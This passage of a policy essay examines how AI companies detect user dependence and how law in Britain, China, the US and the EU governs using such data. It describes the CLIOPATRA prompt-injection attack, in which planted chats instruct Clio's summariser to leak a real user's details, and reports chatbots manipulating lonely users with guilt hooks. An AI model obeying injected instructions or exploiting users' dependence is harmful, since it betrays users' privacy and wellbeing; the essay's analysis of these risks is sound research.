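| Doesn't check, keeps marketing | £2,000 | £500 | £0 | £1,500 |
| Checks, keeps marketing | £2,000 | £5,000 | £20 | −£3,020 |
| Checks, stops marketing and loses him | £0 | £0 | £20 | −£20 |

The operator does best by not checking. Once it has checked and found a problem, it does better to stop selling to the customer than to continue. Liability for knowing therefore protects customers whose problems the operator discovers, but discourages it from checking. Not checking remains the best choice unless the chance of losing a claim rises above about 20%, or a regulator adds an expected penalty of more than £1,520 for failing to check.

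Liability for what a company *should* have known raises that chance, but only if courts can say what a careful company would have noticed. That is easier where a regulator has already listed the required checks, as the Gambling Commission has for VIPs. The Court of Appeal similarly suggested that a court considering fairness could look at whether an operator had broken the Commission's codes. Under its ruling on consent, however, the company's knowledge makes no difference to whether consent is valid, so on that point the company gains nothing by checking or by staying ignorant.

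A company required to check for harm can still avoid finding any by setting the threshold so high that the system hardly ever flags anyone. This happened with RTM, whether or not Sky intended it. A regulator would therefore need to ask how many customers a detector misses, as well as whether the company has one.

Customers may also keep quiet about a problem if they would lose something by disclosing it. In 2020 the Commission asked whether anyone who had ever used a national self-exclusion scheme should be barred from VIP schemes, and respondents warned that a lifetime ban could deter people from excluding themselves. Similarly, if users lost access to a chatbot after telling it about a compulsion, they would soon learn not to mention it.

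### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

A gambling company can calculate exactly how much a customer has lost. It is harder to know whether she can afford the losses, but a regulator can at least write a rule based on the amount. No equivalent figure exists for the harm or benefit of the office worker's nightly conversations.

A limit on losses saves a gambler money but takes away some enjoyment. Limiting how much someone can use an AI assistant would often take away something useful, so an AI company has much less reason than a bookmaker to treat heavy use alone as a warning sign.

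The companies' incentives also differ. A gambling operator earns more with every pound a gambler loses. A subscriber who talks to an assistant all night pays the same monthly fee as one who opens it twice a week, and costs more to serve. Under a flat fee, her dependence benefits the company mainly because she is unlikely to cancel and might accept a higher price. An AI company that charged by the message or showed advertisements would have incentives closer to the gambling operator's, because it would earn more from heavier use.

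In one respect, though, an AI company would find it harder to claim ignorance. Sky had to infer RTM's condition mostly from his transactions, whereas the office worker might tell the assistant outright that she cannot stop. The Court of Appeal's remarks about a customer who makes a condition known did not address messages that only software has read. If such a message counts as telling the company, many vulnerable users have already told AI companies about their condition. If it doesn't, a company could stay ignorant by keeping employees from reading the chats, even while its model adjusts its replies to what users confide.

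## Laws that require dependence detection and laws that limit profiling

Britain makes gambling operators look for signs of harm, and China now expects something similar of companies that offer AI companions. Its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball describes them as one of the first comprehensive national policies on companion chatbots.

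### The Chinese draft and the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025. They would have legally required providers to assess users' emotions and "their degree of dependency on the products and services" (translation from Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).

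The final text, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), drops that instruction and softens several other duties, but adds fines.

| | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are and intervene in cases of addiction | Be able to warn of overdependence, and remind users who show signs of it that they are reading AI output |
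| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt the user to stop for a while | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Stated intention of suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only where the data are sensitive personal information |
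| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The final Measures still require some detection, because a provider cannot warn people of overdependence it has no way to notice. But they don't specify what to measure, and a provider must remind a user only when it "discovers" signs of dependence. As in gambling, this might give companies a reason to limit how much they detect.

The required response, a pop-up, at least suits a detector that is often wrong, since a mistaken pop-up does little harm. The Measures call for alerting a relative only in extreme cases, such as a clear statement of suicidal intent or a major loss of property.

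It is less clear that the pop-up will help dependent users. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become emotionally dependent. But the teenagers on Reddit described earlier felt guilt towards companions they already knew were artificial.

To give the two-hour notice, a provider only has to time each user's session. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the notice among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the translated text it applies to everyone. The office worker would not receive it if she talked for only an hour every night.

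The Measures might also not cover her. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. She uses her assistant to draft emails during the day but also confides in it at night, so the exclusion may or may not apply.

A technical standard may settle the matter. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, reported that China's cybersecurity standards committee had asked for submissions. They describe a proposal by one of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a conversation counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions:

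- The AI is currently recognising the user's emotions.
- The results affect its replies.
- It writes in a "structured empathetic style".

Under this test, a company could avoid the duty to warn dependent users by switching off the software that might detect them. An assistant that recognised distress and answered more gently would meet the first two conditions, so the rules would apply to it, but they would not cover an assistant that was always warm and had no emotion recognition, because it would meet only the third.

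Some companies have withdrawn features instead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were removing user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen assistants. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that a third assistant, Yuanbao, suspended its agent features. Because of the rules, users attached to these agents lost access to them before a detector could assess the relationship.

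### Whether a Chinese provider can use its own dependence data

Suppose a companion service in China labels the office worker as overdependent so that it can show her the required reminder, and its marketing team then asks for the label. No article of the Measures limits the use of dependence data to protecting users. The Measures generally forbid the company from giving her conversations to third parties without her consent, but the marketing team is not a third party. The Measures also require access controls, but the company decides who gets access.

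The Measures restrict how the marketing team could use the label. A provider may not make inducing dependence an objective of its service. When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not keep her there by continuing the conversation, so the line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably be illegal. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead her into unreasonable decisions that harm her interests, which 段 and colleagues think includes improper pressure to spend money.

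The notification at 10:50 p.m. is harder to classify. A regulator could say it induces dependence, and the company could reply that she was already dependent and likes the service. The article that bans inducing dependence also refers to harm to the user's real relationships. If regulators have to prove that harm, they will need evidence about her life outside the app.

Charging her more at renewal might break a different rule, China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which bans unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The regulation covers generative algorithms as well as video feeds. China's general privacy law also requires companies to process personal data only in ways directly related to a clear and reasonable purpose, though a company could try to satisfy this by listing personalisation as a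 purpose from the start.

The limits on training leave another gap. Singer and Sheehan predicted that regulators would soften the draft's consent rule because almost all Chinese AI companies train on their users' conversations. Under the final rule, a user's statement that they are lonely may well count as sensitive personal information, but the time a user returns probably does not. If so, the Measures let a provider train a model on return visits without separate consent, even though this can reward the model for retaining dependent users.

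The fines are too small to deter a large company. A service with 100,000 monthly users has to submit a security assessment to the authorities. If nobody has been harmed, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, or one yuan per user for a service of that size. The authorities can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), the Chinese governance researcher Xin Yanyan warns that operators may exploit intimate disclosures commercially, and says that the proper limits of platform intervention remain unsettled. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and want mental condition taken into account. That could protect more dependent adults, but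 companies would have to assess the mental health of many more users.

### American laws on crises and engagement tactics

American states have mostly required companies to detect suicidal thoughts, not dependence. California's *Companion chatbots* law (SB 243, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods. Operators must also suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors.

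A committee analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits. The enacted law does neither. In September 2026, California passed another law requiring chatbot developers to undergo audits and publish yearly assessments of risks to children, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

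New York's first companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell all users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for suicidal users. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All of these laws require a crisis procedure. In Connecticut and Rhode Island the procedure must also cover threats against other people, and in Georgia and Washington it must also cover eating disorders.

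Some newer laws also restrict the tactics that keep users attached. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes two, in Oregon and Washington, that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from acting lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to leave, a common tactic in the study of farewells. Oregon also targets variable rewards that maximise engagement. Washington's longer list includes excessive praise meant to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, and encouraging a minor to rely exclusively on the companion.

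A regulator can check whether a chatbot makes a guilt appeal without knowing how attached the user is, so these rules do not require anyone to estimate dependence. But operators may have to estimate age. Oregon's limits apply when an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and Gluck thinks this probably obliges companies to act on behavioural signals. These limits would not protect the office worker, because she is an adult.

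New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, is stricter. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors from 1 January 2027. Violations carry a penalty of up to $25,000. The banned features include flattery and optimising engagement in any way that overrides the companion's safety guardrails, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the bill.

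Another of its bans comes close to limiting the use of dependence data. A companion may not generate replies using information about a minor's personal matters, health or well-being that it obtained more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a teenager revealed a fear of being a bad friend, the companion could not use this the next evening to keep them talking. But as Fox Rothschild describes the rule, the companion also could not mention that the teenager had talked to nobody else all week. Since the ban covers only the companion's replies, a separate pop-up saying so might still be legal.

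Laws about what a chatbot may write could also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, a concern Gluck raises about Oregon's limits. 段 and colleagues describe a federal case in Florida against Character.AI. The court declined at an early stage to accept that a language model's output is automatically protected speech, and it let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. That reasoning may help states defend rules about design, but it doesn't settle whether a state can forbid a chatbot to express loneliness.

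California, Oregon and Washington rely more on lawsuits for enforcement than China does. In California and Oregon, an injured user can claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if these are higher. In Washington, users can sue under the state's consumer protection law. If 1,000 users each proved one violation in California, the operator would owe at least $1 million, far more than the largest Chinese fine. But users are unlikely to sue if they do not know that a company has exploited their dependence.

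The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It asked seven companies how they assess and reduce harm to children, make money from engagement, and handle personal information from conversations. The answers could show whether any of them use safety data commercially, but the inquiry only gathers information and does not require companies to detect dependence.

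To find suicidal messages under the state laws' crisis rules, an operator has to screen many conversations. It could use the same software to label dependence with little extra work, and the crisis rules do not address this use. California and Oregon forbid operators from including identifying information in their public reports on crisis referrals, but the provisions that Gluck compares do not stop an operator from using the underlying labels for marketing.

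### The EU's ban on manipulation

EU law bans some ways of exploiting users' dependence but does not require companies to detect it. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

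The bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. They could therefore cover a chatbot that learned in training to target users who are vulnerable to manipulation, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

How many companion apps the bans cover is debatable. Geopolitechs treats emotional dependence as a vulnerability in itself and concludes that a companion designed to hook users would clearly break the law. A narrower reading seems closer to the wording, because the list of vulnerabilities does not include dependence. A regulator relying on the second ban would have to connect dependence to a listed vulnerability, such as a disability or a social situation like extreme isolation. The harm must also be significant. Keeping the office worker for another 82 seconds would probably not qualify, but leading her to abandon her friends might.

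The Act's rules on emotion recognition will not cover many dependence estimates, because they apply only to inferences from biometric data. They could cover a label based on the sound of the office worker's voice, but not one based on what she writes. The difference matters most at work, where the Act bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would add stricter duties such as risk management and human oversight. Geopolitechs notes that a companion used for psychological support could already count as high-risk.

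### What data protection law would do with a dependence label

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an estimate of an identifiable user's dependence is personal data, and calculating it is profiling, meaning automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person.

Purpose limitation bars a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Suppose the office worker's assistant estimates her dependence so that it can suggest breaks, and the company later uses the estimate to time its notifications. The company would have great difficulty defending the new use, because it works against the original purpose, relies on intimate information and could harm her.

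Purpose limitation would be less of an obstacle if the company had announced both purposes from the start, for example in a privacy notice saying that it analyses conversations to keep users safe and to personalise offers. It would still need a legal basis for each use. If it chose consent, a click might be enough in Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, because *RTM v Bonne Terre* has made the test for consent objective for now. Users also have an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, but they can exercise it only if they realise that the profiling is happening.

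The regulation gives health data stronger protection, and one of the main points lawyers can disagree on is whether a dependence label counts as health data. One side can argue that emotional dependence on a chatbot is not a recognised illness and that a score based on visits reveals only a habit. The other can reply that health data include anything that reveals a person's mental health. A label meaning "cannot function without the assistant" seems to reveal this, while one meaning "opens the app every night" may not.

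In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Guidance from the British regulator has put more weight on how certain an inference is and whether the company makes it deliberately. If only 12% of a detector's flags were correct, a company might argue in Britain that they were too uncertain to count as health data, but that argument would be much weaker under the EU court's approach.

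Classifying the dependence label as health data would make it harder to exploit users, but also harder to protect them. The exceptions for emergencies and medical care fit a consumer chatbot poorly, so the company would generally need the user's explicit consent even to calculate a label for break reminders, and some of the most dependent users might refuse.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Break reminders and most other notifications would not qualify, and a price rise from $20 to $25 probably would not either, but locking someone out of an AI companion she relied on might. The rule could therefore restrict a drastic safeguard more than a profitable use of the same dependence score. EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose when they have personalised a price by automated means, but it doesn't forbid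 the practice.

Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million, as 段 and colleagues note, and ordered the company to fix its age checks, according to Geopolitechs. The authority did not rule on the commercial use of dependence estimates, so the questions above remain open.

### European rules on interface design

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One of its examples is making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. This definition may cover an app where people publish characters for others to use, but probably not a private conversation with an assistant. The ban also excludes practices that the GDPR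 or the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

On services that do qualify, the Act bans advertising based on profiling with health data or other sensitive information. It also bans all advertising to minors based on profiling. If a dependence label is health data, a platform could not use it to choose advertisements for the office worker, but it could still use the label to decide how its companion replies to her without violating this ban.

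The European Commission plans to close some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2025 it held a public consultation on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. Depending on its final wording, the Act could cover chatbots that are not platforms and harms too small for the AI Act.

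### What each regime requires

None of these regimes both requires companies to detect dependence and allows them to use the results only to protect users. China comes closest to requiring detection, and the EU comes closest to limiting how the results are used.

| Regime | What providers must detect | What they must then do | What they may not do with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Signs of overdependence, extreme emotions and threats to life or property | Show reminders, offer help and, in extreme cases, alert a guardian or emergency contact | Share conversations without consent, or train on sensitive personal information without separate consent |
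| California's SB 243 | Suicidal ideation | Refer users to a crisis service and, from July 2027, report the yearly number of referrals | Identify users in those reports |
| Oregon and Washington, from 2027 | Suicidal ideation and self-harm | Refer users to crisis services; in Oregon, do more if the user remains at risk | Identify users in yearly reports (Oregon) |
| New York's two laws | Suicidal ideation; users' ages before offering restricted features | Refer users to a crisis service and keep restricted features from minors | Base replies to minors on personal or health information from earlier sessions or more than twelve hours old |
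| EU law | Nothing specific to dependence | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Reuse data for an incompatible purpose, or process health data without explicit consent or another exception |

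## Keeping protective data away from commercial use

The law leaves AI companies much freedom in how they handle dependence data. A company's own policies and the way its engineers build its systems therefore largely determine whether a label meant for break reminders is also used in a marketing campaign.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read, correct or delete a summary of what it remembers. But the summary may leave things out, and OpenAI can still use earlier context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations" even when memory is off.

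In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print its profile of him. The profile included the age of his account, how many days he had been active in the past week and month, and the average length of his messages. It listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good "interaction quality" and 9 as bad, and described him as someone who "frequently cross-validates information". The profile didn't mention dependence, but how often someone uses ChatGPT and whether they check its answers are close to the signals researchers use to estimate it. The statistics weren't entirely reliable, since one counted two active days in a one-day period. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since redesigned the feature, so current profiles may look different.

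*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT memories, reports that 52% contained psychological information about the user and 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it.

### What advertising systems may use

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. They can appear on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memory can help decide which ads a user sees if she has ad personalisation switched on. OpenAI's system matches ads to users, so advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

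OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, bar ads from conversations that show loneliness, grief or "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". To apply this rule, the system that places ads needs some estimate of whether a conversation shows dependence, so a commercial system already uses such an estimate, in this case to protect the user. But the rule covers only where ads appear. If the office worker confides something at eleven at night and sees no ad, the rule leaves open whether what she said may help to choose the ad she sees when she asks about weekend trips the next morning.

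Meta has used conversations with its AI to personalise ads and recommended posts since 16 December 2025. For example, someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots (Meta, 2025). The company promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics and a few other topics to show ads. Loneliness and dependence aren't on its list, and the promise doesn't cover the posts and reels that keep people scrolling. Naidu's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers metadata related to AI chats. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), signed by 36 organisations, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice.

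OpenAI comes closest to a promise about safety data in describing its safety summaries, the short notes that help ChatGPT recognise risks across conversations. It says in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and does not design them for general personalisation. The notes do not cover dependence. None of these OpenAI and Meta policies expressly bars the company from using a safety flag to set a price, time a notification or choose an offer.

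Users seem to care who uses such inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that software had drawn from their chats. The participants were more curious than distressed, and even those with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the assistant's provider making and using the inferences. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. The study was small and covered personal inferences in general, not dependence in particular.

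Advertising also gives OpenAI more reason to value heavy use, because free users who send more messages create more opportunities to show ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and tools. When they reach the lower limit, they may see a banner offering a paid plan or the return of ads. The limit could otherwise be a useful stopping point for someone trying to cut down. The heaviest users reach it most often, so OpenAI can reach them with the offer without estimating their dependence.

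### Studying groups instead of individuals

A company can find out whether its product makes people dependent without keeping a score for each customer. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
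2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that reveals private information.

An analyst could learn that 2% of evening conversations involve someone with nobody else to talk to, without learning that the office worker is one of them. In tests, Clio placed artificial conversations in the right category 94% of the time, and an audit of 5,000 real ones found no private information in the final groups.

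Anthropic (2026) describes how it let three outside research groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. The study provided useful evidence about reliance without scoring individual users.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that the minimum group size can fail. If the minimum is 50, an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom can write 49 chats that resemble that person's. The group then contains 49 fake conversations and one real one, and instructions hidden in the fakes tell the summarising model to reveal what else the real one contains. In tests on a local copy of Clio with invented patients, the researchers recovered the patient's disease in up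 to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls such an attack possible but impractical, partly because random sampling would have to select enough of the fake chats. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats. Even then, a target with 60 conversations would have only a 6% chance of appearing in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the finished results and failed, but this did not test an attack using planted chats. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

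For dependence data, though, the greater risk is inside the company. Anthropic states that the list of threats it checks Clio against does not cover its own internal use of the tool. It tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations when they research broad patterns. For safety investigations, however, Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Anthropic needs those links to ban spammers, for example, but they make an individual's privacy depend on how staff configure Clio and who has access.

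Group results could help a growth team too. If they showed that lonely users come back more often when the assistant uses pet names, a company could have it use pet names with everybody, without identifying anyone. The company also couldn't learn from group results that the office worker needs help. Anthropic draws a fresh random sample for each of its studies, so they can't show how one person's use changes over months.

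### Keeping the estimate on the user's device

A phone or laptop could calculate the estimate of a user's dependence and store it locally. The app would count late sessions, detect when the user pastes text without reading it, and show a reminder, all without sending the estimate to the company's servers. The marketing team could not look it up, and a hacker who broke into the company's database would not find it.

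This suits signals that the company doesn't already have, such as whether the office worker edits a draft after pasting it into her email program. It gives less protection to data about emotional reliance, because the large assistants generally run on company servers, so the company already receives her messages and could calculate a second estimate from them. The company also writes the app, so it could release an update that uploads the score.

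Users could send less revealing messages. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, researchers trained openly available models to reword people's questions. More than 94% of the reworded questions kept a similar meaning but no longer tied the person to sensitive information. That could work well for a question about tax, but less well for someone who wants comfort after a breakup and has to mention it.

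The company might still want to know how common dependence is. Each phone could report its label truthfully half the time and otherwise report the result of a coin toss. A single "yes" would reveal very little about the user. If 0.15% of users were dependent and the labels were accurate, a "yes" would raise the chance that the sender was dependent to only about 0.45%. But with a million phones, the margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points, more than the 0.15% being measured. With 100 million phones it would fall to 0.017 points, so only a very large company could use this method to measure dependence this rare.

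### Labels that expire and teams that cannot read them

A company that does store an estimate can store it in less detail. The office worker's record could read "offer extra reminders until 1 March" instead of listing a precise score and what she confided. A leak would then reveal less about her, and one bad winter would not stay on her record for years.

However, a yes-or-no label is enough for a marketing team to decide whom to notify. A company that keeps the chats can also recalculate the label after it expires. Copies of the information may remain even after the original is deleted. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. An effective expiry date would have to cover the chats, the copies and any marketing list that used the label. But deleting the data every week would make it harder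 to detect dependence that grows over six months.

A company can also store the label where growth and advertising staff cannot read it. The safety system would send only instructions, such as "show a reminder" or "no ad here", and would log everyone who opened the underlying record. This would stop a marketing employee from searching directly for dependent customers.

The instructions could still reveal the label. If "no ad here" were used only for dependent users, anyone who could see where ads were missing could identify them. OpenAI also withholds ads from conversations about politics, gambling, weapons and many other subjects, so under its rules a missing ad reveals little about the user.

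A more serious weakness is that the growth team can build its own estimate of user dependence, using an ordinary churn model or a measure of habit like the one in Kuaishou's recommender. Restricting access to the safety label doesn't prevent this. A company would have to ban the harmful use itself, such as charging more to people who seem unable to leave, whatever data a team used to find them.

### Letting users see and correct the estimate

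*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that displays the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because the underlying model, Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B, had no stored user profile, the researchers generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of known characteristics and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise each characteristic from the model's internal activity.

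Users could also change the estimates by shifting the chatbot's internal activity in a particular direction, which changed its replies. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the panel while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six exchanges, its estimates of their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, the estimates were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to control them (6.0). Five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and some worried about targeted advertising. But one said that if such a model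 of her existed, she would "rather see it". Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, so other people might react differently.

Because the probes read the model's internal activity, a panel like this might reveal inferences that a chatbot makes during a conversation and never stores. Chen and colleagues did not test dependence, which would be harder to display well. Their participants knew their own gender and could tell when the panel had it wrong, but people who are becoming dependent may not know it, so they may not be able to tell whether the panel is right.

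If the office worker could change her dependence estimate to "not dependent", she could switch off help that she needs. But if she couldn't change it, she would have no remedy against a false label, and when a condition is rare, most labels may be false. One compromise would be to let her refuse any commercial use of the estimate, and any extra safeguards based on it, while she keeps the basic reminders that everyone gets. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Even if they could see the estimate, they would not know whether the company respected that limit.

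### An audit with matched users

Outsiders could test whether a company treats dependent users differently by creating pairs of simulated users. An audit might work like this:

1. The auditor sets up pairs of accounts with the same age, country, device and plan, and randomly chooses one account in each pair to show signs of dependence.
2. For four weeks, both accounts ask the same work questions at the same hours and discuss the same personal topics. One says that nobody else understands her and that she can't stop coming back. The other mentions friends and other plans.
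3. Both accounts then send identical test messages, including a request for feedback on a mediocre business plan, a goodbye and a question about how to cancel.
4. People who do not know which account is which rate the replies. The auditor also records every price, offer and notification.

Since a protective assistant would also treat the two accounts differently, the direction of each difference matters.

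| What the auditor compares | Suggests exploitation of the dependent user | Suggests protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | More questions or teasers after a goodbye | A short, friendly farewell |
| Flattery | More praise for the same mediocre plan | Equally honest criticism |
| Offers | Higher prices, more upgrade offers, late notifications | Fewer offers, no late notifications |
| Leaving | More steps or guilt appeals before cancelling | The same steps as for anyone else, or fewer |

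If independent-seeming users got a hook after 10% of goodbyes and dependent-seeming users after 20%, the auditor would need about 200 accounts in each group, each saying goodbye once, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate for dependent-seeming users were 15%, the auditor would need nearly 700 accounts in each group.

Since both accounts are active at the same times, this design would miss a company that targeted people based on when they visit. A second set of pairs could send the same messages on different schedules. A more practical obstacle is that companies look for automated accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to find and ban a network of them. Auditors would probably need legal protection, or an agreement that shields their accounts without identifying them to the product teams.

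An auditor with access to the company's systems could rerun real decisions with the dependence label switched. If the office worker's renewal price changed, the pricing software would be using the label. If the price stayed the same, the software might still be using a substitute, such as her visit history, so the auditor should also compare the prices and notifications that real users with high and low dependence estimates receive.

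Anthropic's programme for outside researchers doesn't go that far, since it shows them only group results, but they do write their own questions. A team could ask whether the user seems dependent and whether Claude tries to prolong the conversation, then check how often the two occur together. The questions would have to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", because Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one.

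### The same protection for everyone

A company could also give all users the same protection without estimating anyone's dependence. The assistant would let users end a conversation without trying to keep them talking, and cancelling would take no more steps than signing up. Notifications would stop at night unless the user asked for them, and everyone would get a reminder after an hour of continuous use.

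This would help protect privacy, because there would be no safety label for a marketing team to find. Nobody would be wrongly labeled, either. The company would have no reason to avoid discovering a customer's problem, because its duties would not depend on what it knew. Auditing would also be easier, since any test account should get the same treatment as any other.

The disadvantage is that most of the protection goes to people who don't need it. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users had heightened attachment. Sending everyone one reminder would reach all 1,500, but it would take about 667 reminders for each attached user reached. The imaginary detector would take only about eight, sending 11,335 reminders to reach 1,350 attached users, but it would miss the other 150. Whether 667 is too many depends on the safeguard. A pop-up interrupts people's work, and they may learn to ignore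 it. A polite farewell barely inconveniences ordinary users, so there is little reason to reserve it for people a detector has flagged.

General reminders may also be too weak for the people who most need help. A suggestion to take a break probably would not have ended Allan Brooks's weeks of delusion.

An assistant can give some extra help without storing a score. If the office worker says she can't stop, the assistant can respond in that conversation. She could also ask for stricter limits, which helped people cut their social media use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But people who don't recognise a problem will not ask for limits, and a single conversation may not reveal a pattern that builds up over months. The case for keeping individual estimates is therefore strongest for serious harm that develops slowly, and weak for ordinary break reminders.

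### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI and Anthropic have published commitments on reliance. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to support users' connections with other people. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people would endorse their reliance on it if they thought it over. OpenAI also says in its advertising principles that it does not "optimize for time spent" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

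| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they would need the company to show |
|---|---|---|
| Models support human connections and healthy reliance | Replies in test conversations | What the company rewarded in training |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Hooks and notifications in test accounts | Staff targets and the measures that decide A/B tests |
| OpenAI places no ads in conversations that show dependence | Whether ads appear in simulated conversations | How often real cases slip through, and whether memories of them influence later ads |
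| OpenAI uses safety summaries only for serious concerns | Very little | Who opened the summaries and which systems used them |
| Anthropic restricts account-linked safety results to authorised staff | Very little | Access records |

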